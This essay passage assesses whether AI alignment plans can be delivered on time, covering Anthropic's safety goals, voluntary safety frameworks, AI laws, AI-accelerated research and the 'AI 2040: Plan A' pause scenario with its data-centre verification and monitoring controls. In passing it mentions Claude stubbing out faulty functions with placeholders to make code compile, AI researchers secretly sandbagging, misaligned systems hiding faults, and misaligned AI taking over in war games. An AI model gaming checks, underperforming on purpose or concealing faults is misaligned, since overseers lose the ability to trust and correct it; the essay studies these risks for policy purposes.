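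In the same essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, which is later than the company's goal. He also thought that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The company's goal therefore seems to be based more on when the method would be needed than on when he was confident it would be ready. People who write alignment plans face the same temptation to choose the date by need when an honest estimate falls after the hard deadline.

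Researchers have made progress on interpretability. By the time of the essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic now uses such tools to assess models before release. When it examined its model Mythos 5, it found signs that the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressions.

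Finding some problems is still far from reliably detecting most of them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that partly understanding a model can create false confidence.

"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, so Anthropic has between four weeks and thirteen months left. People may still disagree then about whether it succeeded, because nobody has a full list of any model's problems and so can't calculate what share of them a method detects.

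### Anthropic's smaller goals

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording and date of each goal after the company completes, changes or drops it, so outsiders can measure delays from the first target date.

| Goal | Original date | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March | None |
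| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April | A day at most |
| Work out the cost of extreme security practices | 15 May 2026 | Done on 30 September | 4½ months |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July | A week at most |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done | None |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired | – |
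| Beat outside testers at finding ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 | 12 weeks early |

Three of the seven goals were clearly met on time, and two more were met at most a week late. That record is much better than most for projects and laws. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results itself, and most of the tasks were small enough to finish in a few months without anyone else's agreement.

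Anthropic met a more difficult goal early. In February it was only moderately confident that it could build a system to match the hundreds of people it pays to look for ways around its safeguards. In October it reported that the new system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and had taken a day or two instead of weeks or months.

Anthropic did worst on the goal most directly about alignment. It planned to check samples of its training data routinely against Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, and to test its own arguments that the models are aligned. It stopped the routine checks for a sensible reason, that they found nothing other reviews had missed, but it also tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic hasn't yet replaced the goal and says it is considering which alignment goals work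 best. Several of its larger goals are due in 2027, including a broad improvement in security by July.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

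METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, tracked the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By its count, ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by March 2025, so at most 63% met the February deadline. IBM and Samsung had published something that fell short of a framework for severe risks, and four others had published nothing. Four more companies joined the agreement a few days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), and two of them had published by March, bringing the total to twelve out of twenty.

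The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that six of the sixteen companies (38%) had fulfilled every part of the promise. It counted Meta and xAI as failures, while METR's list includes both, though it marks xAI's framework as a draft. The two counts are compatible because METR counted documents, while the Midas Project compared their contents with the companies' promises.

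Most companies that missed the date remained overdue. In November 2025, eight of the twenty still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had none, and its reviewers were still asking the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Regulators kept working through their overdue Dodd-Frank rules because the law still required them, but a company that ignores a voluntary promise may face few consequences once the summit is over.

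Publishing a framework is also only a formal step. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores were low. They found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since industries such as aviation have had decades to develop their methods.

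### Promises to pause

Some of the most important safety commitments depend on an event instead of a date. In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new capability level and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

The policy seems to have worked for the first demanding set of safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people from using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 and says the policy pushed it to develop better ways of blocking dangerous content. But in February 2026, before its models reached the higher levels, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

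Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards. Anthropic had also struggled to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

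That last problem would also affect an alignment plan whose deadline is the arrival of dangerous AI. If nobody can tell whether a model has reached the dangerous level, a developer can pass the deadline without knowing it.

Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, and thought it more honest to change the policy openly. That is a reasonable defence of the company's conduct, but a plan that relied on the original promise still lost a component before anyone had to deliver it, just as when EU governments removed difficult measures from their recovery plans. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May.

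The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that its panel includes several researchers who share its concerns. This is a good reason to be careful with the institute's grades, but less reason to doubt that the pledges changed, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

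### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. The first two stages began on time. Bans on a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025.

Putting the act into practice went less smoothly. A code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models could comply was ten weeks late. It still came out three weeks before the rules took effect, so the delay left companies less time to prepare but didn't hold up the law. Many countries also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the act.

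The technical standards caused more trouble. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but the bodies were still working on them at the end of the year. The act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The standards turn these general duties into specific things a company can test.

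In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late and companies would otherwise have to comply without them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member countries agreed to move the main date from August 2026 to December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

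### American state laws

Colorado's AI act, signed in May 2024, was also delayed. It was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, and it applied to both developers and the businesses that use their systems. The governor had doubts when he signed it. Legislators failed to agree on changes at a special session in August 2025 and instead moved the act's start from February to June 2026.

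California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the companies it covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

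The four laws demand very different amounts of work.

| Law | Who must act | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A few very large developers | Publish a framework, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few very large developers | Publish a framework, report incidents |
| Colorado's original act | Developers and many ordinary businesses | Assess systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination |
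| EU rules for high-risk AI | Developers and users in 27 countries, standards bodies, national authorities | Meet detailed requirements and show compliance before sale |

The less demanding laws have stayed on schedule, unlike the more demanding ones. SB 53 was also easier to introduce because several of the companies it covers had already written frameworks. Anthropic counts this as a success for its voluntary policy, since it had hoped such policies would inform later laws.

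In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. The governor vetoed it. SB 53 therefore took effect on time partly because it required less, and a count of laws that met their starting dates would leave out SB 1047. If an alignment plan needs a law that can stop a dangerous model from being developed, the fact that SB 53 was on time is weak evidence that such a law would be too.

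### National governments and international agreements

In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2022) looked for public evidence that US federal agencies had done what two executive orders and a law from 2019 and 2020 required of them on AI. They found it for fewer than 40% of the requirements. For example, 88% of the agencies they examined hadn't published a plan setting out their authority to regulate AI, and about half or more hadn't filed a list of the ways they used it.

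Some agencies may have done the work without publishing anything, so the true rate could be higher. Many of these requirements were also modest paperwork, such as listing the agency's own AI systems. An agency that doesn't do that on time might struggle much more to inspect systems belonging to others.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 appears to have gone much better. It gave agencies dozens of tasks, many due within months, and in July 2024 the White House reported that they had finished every task due by then on time. This was the government's assessment of itself, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier study. But detailed tasks, short deadlines and attention from the White House may well have helped.

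Then President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. An on-time rate would count these tasks as successes, but an alignment plan needs its legal requirements to last until dangerous AI arrives and for some time afterwards.

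International agreements have moved more slowly. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. A month before that deadline, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking countries to agree on the basic principle that humans must keep control of AI. His office said on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks.

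The red-lines deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement its supporters wanted. The people who chose the date had no power to sign a treaty, so missing it would not break a promise. It would still be a warning about dates in alignment plans, because researchers often write those plans and can't commit governments to them either.

### A 2024 strategy compared with events

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a three-part post from April, looks back at a whole strategy instead of a single promise. Its author describes how people working on AI safety hoped to succeed as of mid-2024:

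1. buy time, mainly through voluntary promises to pause if models became dangerous and through government red lines;
2. build AI systems that could double or triple the speed of research, and find ways to align or control them well enough to use them; and
3. use their work to solve the remaining technical and policy problems before much more powerful systems arrived.

The plan gave no dates for these steps, so it doesn't belong in the table. But its steps depend on each other much as the components of an alignment plan do.

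The first step has gone badly. The second part of *Have we already lost?* concludes that companies are unlikely to keep promises to pause if their competitors haven't made them. The author helped to write an early proposal for such policies, which makes the admission more convincing. The post adds that AI has advanced at the faster end of what people expected, that ambitious technical research such as interpretability has largely not succeeded, and that the US government elected in 2024 opposes much of the AI safety agenda. That election made both domestic laws and international cooperation less likely, so it is a good example of components failing together.

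People did most of what the strategy called for. They joined Anthropic, built tests for dangerous abilities and worked on techniques for controlling current models. But some of this work didn't have the effects they wanted, much like the EU reforms that governments completed without significant results.

The author still answers no to the question in the title. Practical methods for aligning current models have worked somewhat better than expected, and governments outside the United States may have more influence than they seemed to in 2024. The post is one person's quickly written view, and a commenter objected that the plan belonged to one group of researchers, not the whole field. The written steps are still useful because people making newer plans can check whether they depend on the same assumptions.

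### How the kinds of commitment differ

Five entries in the main table are dates when a law, or part of one, was due to start applying, and three started on time. Legal start dates have an advantage over most deadlines because, like the euro's, they arrive automatically unless legislators intervene. The EU also needed people to produce a code, a set of standards and a full list of national authorities, and none of these was complete on its due date.

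Companies did fairly well when they only had to publish a document or finish a small project, and much worse with commitments that could have stopped them from releasing a product. They changed this second kind of commitment before it was tested. An alignment plan needs both kinds, and companies' record of publishing promised documents is a poor guide to whether they will hold back a product.

With only five cases, three of them on time, the 95% confidence interval for the on-time rate runs from about 23% to 88%. This calculation treats the five as independent, but three come from the same EU act, so the true uncertainty is larger. If the EU act counts as one law that was partly late, only one of the three laws was fully on time.

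The sample also favours short projects. Most of these promises date from 2023 or later, so the completed ones can include a report due in six weeks but not yet a ten-year project. Long and difficult commitments enter the record early only if somebody abandons or postpones them. On the other hand, journalists probably pay more attention to broken promises than to safety measures that arrive on schedule, and companies may finish a lot of safety work without announcing a date for it.

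## Whether AI makes reform faster

The argument's fourth premise is that the past record carries over to AI. One objection, an instance of the reference class problem, is that almost nobody in that record had capable AI to help them. If AI can now do in days what used to take a team a year, the on-time rates for dams, banking rules and welfare reforms may understate how quickly alignment plans would be delivered.

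### How fast AI can work

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust in May 2026. He reports that he converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has a reason to present Claude favourably, but Bun's code is public.

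Conditions were unusually good because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked whatever language Bun was written in, so Claude could quickly find out whether a change had broken something. Even so, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude at first replaced some of the faulty functions with placeholders, much as a government might pass a law to satisfy a lender and change nothing else.

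Writing the code was also only part of the job. Sumner merged the new version into the main project on 14 May. His team put it through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. The programmer Willison (2026) reported that it still wasn't in a full release on 19 July, 77 days after the rewrite began and 66 days after merging. If a version written by hand had needed the same 66 days after merging, it would have taken about 431 days to reach that point. On that assumption, AI made the coding 33 times faster but the whole project only about six times faster. The whole project would be about nine times faster if it counted as delivered in June, when Anthropic began using the new version in one of its own products.

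METR's time horizon is a more general measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR (2026), the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

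The trend is better established than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Ordinary work may also be much harder for AI than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

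### Where the work piles up

AI does so well at some kinds of work partly because the answers can be checked quickly. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and some kinds of programming, a computer can check a proposed solution at almost no cost. AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work, which has produced better partial answers to problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and the result may settle only part of the question. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have seen the same speedup.

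When AI speeds up one stage of a process, work can accumulate at the next. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*, who said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of them also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. When backlogs grow, the number of new ideas overstates the number of new results. Science hasn't necessarily slowed down, though, because a laboratory with a growing backlog may be running as many experiments as before and have better ideas to choose from.

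Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them checking its answers. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Still, 98% of the scientists surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

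In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect similar bottlenecks across society. They think AI will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want researchers to ask how trials could be faster. Operation Warp Speed gives some support to this, because companies saved time by overlapping stages they would normally run one after another.

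Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up social change too. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he imagines AI systems that think 100 times as fast as people. He expects society to change at a rate "somewhere in between" its usual pace and 100 times that, because people would still think at their usual speed but would get advice from those systems. That range is too wide to predict the date of a treaty, but it suggests that the past pace of reform is closer to a minimum than a forecast, if the advice is good and officials take it.

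### A plan that takes 72 months

Suppose an alignment plan needs 24 months of technical work, then 30 months to pass a law based on it, then 18 months to build an institution to enforce the law, for a total of 72 months. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, that stage shrinks to 2.4 months and the total falls to about 50, a reduction of 30%. Even if the technical work took no time, the plan would still take 48 months.

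Faster technical work might save no time if the stages overlapped. If legislators could work on the law while researchers developed the technique, the two stages together would take 30 months, the time needed for the law. Finishing the research in 2.4 months would still leave the total at 48 months.

AI can shorten the plan much more if it also helps with the law and the institution. Suppose drafting and analysis take 10 of the 30 months of legislation, and writing procedures and setting up computer systems take 8 of the 18 months of institution-building. Suppose also that AI does all of this work ten times faster too.

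| Stage | Without AI | Technical work sped up | Some legal and institutional work sped up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 24 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Legislation | 30 months | 30 months | 21 months |
| Institution-building | 18 months | 18 months | 10.8 months |
| Total | 72 months | 50.4 months | 34.2 months |

The total falls by just over half. AI hasn't shortened 30 of the remaining 34 months of work, so even much better AI would make little further difference unless it could help with that work.

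### Laws, treaties and inspectors

Drafting and analysis are the easiest legal tasks to speed up. AI can compare a bill with existing law, estimate its costs, and sort thousands of public comments. That could shorten the time US agencies take to turn a proposed rule into a final one. But AI also makes comments and lawsuits easier to write, so agencies could get more of both.

Faster drafting doesn't help when the obstacle is disagreement, as with the unfinished American rule on bankers' bonuses and California's vetoed SB 1047. In both cases a draft existed, but someone with the power to block it opposed it. An AI adviser might find a compromise that people had missed, but it can't make decision-makers accept it.

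Elections also happen on fixed dates. Ratifying a treaty in the US Senate takes two-thirds of the senators present, and if the votes aren't there, supporters may have to wait up to two years for a chance to change who sits in the Senate. Ratification doesn't have to take long, since legislators can move quickly when they want to, as they often do in a crisis, but AI can't easily give them the will to do it.

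Inspection looks more promising. An AI system can run thousands of safety tests or read a data centre's records overnight, and Anthropic's automated search for ways around its safeguards is already much faster than its human testers. An inspectorate that used such tools would need fewer trained staff, and hiring and training staff is one of the slower parts of building an institution. But the inspectorate would have to make sure the AI was reliable and that the companies being inspected hadn't influenced it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even AI with general human abilities wouldn't necessarily allow a bureaucracy to run without people.

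Trust between governments is probably the hardest part to speed up. AI could help design equipment that checks compliance, but each country's experts would want to examine the equipment themselves. Kokotajlo thinks a US–China deal would need less trust than people assume. He compares it to US–Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials were in constant contact even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. Governments that cooperated this way could begin before settling every detail. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking them, and it is unclear whether the United States and China will see AI the same way.

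Public bodies also have to adopt AI before it can help them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI will take at least ten years to go from being able to do 90% of office-type jobs to actually doing half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread in a similar way. The post predicts that regulation would cause most of any long delay, but adds that AI could speed up its own adoption, for instance by doing the work of the IT department that an organisation would otherwise have to hire.

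### The deadline moves closer

AI progress that speeds up a plan also brings forward the date by which the plan must be ready. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is that AI abilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

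Suppose dangerous AI would have arrived in month 60 at the old pace. The 72-month plan would have been a year late. The next table shows what happens to the two faster versions of the plan if AI progress also speeds up.

| Pace of AI progress | Deadline | 50-month plan | 34-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Month 60 | 10 months early | 26 months early |
| 1.3 times faster | Month 46 | 4 months late | 12 months early |
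| Twice as fast | Month 30 | 20 months late | 4 months late |
| Three times as fast | Month 20 | 30 months late | 14 months late |

When AI progresses at twice the old pace, its help shortens the plan by 22 months, but the deadline moves up to month 30, so the plan misses it by 20 months instead of 12. Speeding up the technical work further wouldn't be enough to meet the deadline, because the law and the institution alone take 48 months. Once AI progress is more than 1.25 times as fast as before, this plan is late however quickly researchers finish. The row for the old pace is roughly what an agreement to slow AI development would aim for, with AI helping on safety while its own progress is held back.

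The month-60 deadline is invented, but the general point depends on how fast safety work and reform move relative to AI progress. If AI sped up technical safety work and AI progress by the same factor, a purely technical plan that would have met its deadline would still meet it, but a plan that also needs votes and inspectors would fall behind because those parts would speed up less.

Bottlenecks could slow the development of dangerous AI too. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and they may run short of it however many AI assistants they have. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling is evidence that a shortage of computing power isn't yet slowing progress, but that it could do so later. If it did, governments would have more time than the table suggests.

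Safety research may also speed up less than other AI research. Kokotajlo says it lacks quick and reliable feedback, because a misaligned system might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. METR's tests also suggest this. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't judge any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research involves a lot of both designing good tests and judging arguments without a clear right answer. However, METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

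*My AI Opinions* is more hopeful. It notes that AI companies are training their models to do machine learning research, a skill that should transfer at least partly to alignment, and that some alignment work, such as interpretability, has fairly objective measures of success. It says millions of AI researchers no cleverer than the best humans might be able to solve the problem. These researchers would help only if they arrived before AI that people could no longer stop, and if they didn't secretly do the work badly to protect their own goals.

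Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, as able as people and thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. A plan that relies on this speedup therefore also needs AI researchers that people have good reason to trust before most of the technical work can begin.

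## What current alignment plans require, and by when

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a proposal for getting AI to help with alignment before anyone loses control of it. It is written as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and people use the extra time to build AI researchers they can trust. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

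In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, Kokotajlo outlines a scenario in which Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027 and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The winner makes a deal with China in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Both countries stop training new models for about six months while they set up inspections, then resume at a controlled pace. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, they pause again and use that AI to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence in 2040.

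| Component | Date in the scenario | Nearest past case |
|---|---|---|
| US–China deal | 2029 | Nuclear arms treaties |
| Declared chips and data centres | 2029 | Inspections under INF and START I |
| Monitoring equipment | 2029 | EU's Entry/Exit System |
| National regulation of AI companies | From 2029 | Dodd-Frank, EU AI Act |
| Compulsory publication of AI research | When training resumes | Safety frameworks promised in Seoul |
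| Caps and permits for robots and computing power | By 2032 | Montreal Protocol |
| Citizens' dividend | 2033 | Universal Credit |
| Reliable lie detection | 2037 | None close |
| A mature science of alignment | 2038 | None close |

Some of these comparisons are rough. The dividend would be a flat payment to everyone, which is much simpler than Universal Credit. In 2020 the American government sent out its first pandemic payments about three weeks after the law passed. Alignment science has no finished project to compare with, and OpenAI ended its planned four-year attempt to solve the problem after ten months.

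### Checking the data centres

The deal depends on each country being able to see what the other is doing with its AI chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments could order these businesses to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. The governments would find existing chips by using sales records and looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of these chips.

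All these chips would go to two kinds of licensed data centre. One kind would serve customers, whose conversations would stay private. Slow connections between its chips would make training a new model there very inefficient. The other kind would be used for research and training, and its activity would be open to public inspection.

Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, and in 2026 it was still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, designed to check a data centre's records by repeating some of its computations. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that nobody has one yet.

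Even so, Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the plan doesn't need this equipment at the start, because inspectors could visit the data centres and confirm that the machines were off. A crash programme could then build the new, transparent data centres in 6 to 18 months. Late equipment therefore wouldn't break the deal, but it could be enormously expensive, because customers would have no service in the meantime. A long shutdown would also give companies and voters a strong reason to turn against the agreement.

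He estimates that the initial hardware will cost under $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with leaving the machines idle, so it makes sense to develop the equipment before anyone has agreed to use it.

The chip records have no such fallback. If smugglers have brought thousands of chips into China, the Chinese government may not know where they all are, in which case it couldn't prove it was keeping the deal even if it wanted to. Each government therefore needs to track its own chips before the negotiations succeed.

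### Which parts can wait

In 2029 the plan requires an agreement, a nearly complete list of chips, a halt to new training and some way to verify the halt. Most of the rest can come later, but each part has its own deadline.

National regulators have to be ready when training resumes. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would most likely fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the early years while they are still learning the job. The Dodd-Frank agencies were also furthest behind schedule in their own early years.

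The dividend has to arrive before too many people lose their jobs. Alexander puts the first payments in 2033, at $25,000 a year per person. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. If the job losses came a few years sooner than that, the government would have to start the payments sooner too, possibly before the economic growth that is meant to pay for them.

The plan also includes a fail-safe called mutually assured compute destruction. New data centres would have switches that let the rival country disable them, or would stand in third countries where the rival could seize them. In the scenario, America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since 2029. This is meant to prevent a collapse from setting off a faster race than before.

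Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without the fail-safe but would be riskier. He guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. There would be little to destroy in the first year, so the fail-safe could arrive late. But somebody would have to design it into the data centres from the start, because it would be hard to add once they were running.

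Lie detection comes second to last. In the scenario it becomes reliable in 2037, so the deal has to hold for its first eight years without it. Detectors that worked on people would make the deal more stable, because a government that refused the test would look guilty. The scenario also has people bargaining with possibly misaligned AI systems in 2035, two years before anyone can reliably tell whether those systems are lying.

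Alignment science is the most important component of Plan A and has the most flexible date. If researchers haven't solved the problem by 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue. Until then, safety is meant to come mainly from controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. Other AIs would monitor them, and the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. These controls have to work by the time AI reaches expert level in the mid-2030s.

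### Whether half of Plan A would work

Ryan Greenblatt thinks the plan would still do a lot of good if governments carried it out only partly or badly. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying the core is verification and very strong transparency, which "suffices to go pretty far". Greenblatt isn't a neutral judge, since *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists him as one of the scenario's six authors.

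Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues disagreed about how much transparency is essential. He wanted companies to publish nearly all their research, while they thought ordinary auditing would probably do. He argues that a few government auditors could miss something dangerous or be talked out of their concerns, whereas rival companies and outside scientists would notice it quickly. He also thinks full transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

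Some evidence for his view comes from the war games that he and his colleagues run. In about ten of roughly 100 games, both governments were interested in something like Plan A from the start, and these games went much better on average than the rest. But Kokotajlo recalls that in about two of these, the players limited computing power without making research transparent, and learned little about alignment over several years. Then a new American government removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. A game reflects what its players and designers already believe, so this is weak evidence about real governments, but it shows how a plan could gain time for alignment research and then waste it.

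*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different complaint, that the plan explains at length how the two countries would see each other's computing but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. Kokotajlo's description of the plan to 80,000 Hours supports this. He said countries would agree on transparency and then argue, bargain and threaten case by case, in the hope that a more formal process would develop.

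Leaving these decisions until later would make the deal quicker to sign, but the first serious dispute could then come when both countries can see a dangerous experiment and have no agreed way to stop it.

### The robot cap

In the scenario, the countries in the deal let their production of robots and computing power grow at most fourfold a year. By 2032 the American limits are 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies buy permits, which cost about $200,000 per robot. The limits are meant to stop one country from outgrowing the other and to keep either from rebuilding its chip factories quickly if the deal collapses.

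One reviewer expects the cap on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots over the United States, but the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. If the cap were part of the original deal, these arguments could delay the rest of it.

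*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify many kinds of AI agreement, but says that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Many robots would have military uses, and they are much easier to move and hide than a data centre.

The reviewer proposes leaving the cap out of the main deal for a year or two, and the scenario's supporting material seems to predict something similar. That would work, because there would be few robots to limit in 2029. But negotiations on the cap would still have to finish before robots became important enough for one country to refuse it.

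### Objections to the plan as a whole

Mowshowitz lists ten common objections to Plan A, including that America would never do it and that China would never do it. He answers both with "Not with that attitude" and says that anyone who believes them should start working on an alternative. This is a fair reply to people who accept that the danger is real, but it isn't evidence that either government would agree.

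A more specific version of the objection is that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a treaty that kept it permanently behind, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. If so, there may be no deal that both would sign. Kokotajlo answers that China would want a deal once it realised it couldn't catch up. Mowshowitz thinks finding acceptable terms would be difficult at best, but points out that many peace treaties looked impossible until there was enough pressure to sign them.

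The plan also makes sense only if alignment is neither easy nor extremely hard. An easy problem wouldn't require such a burdensome agreement, and if the problem is extremely hard, the agreement might collapse before researchers solve it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development completely.

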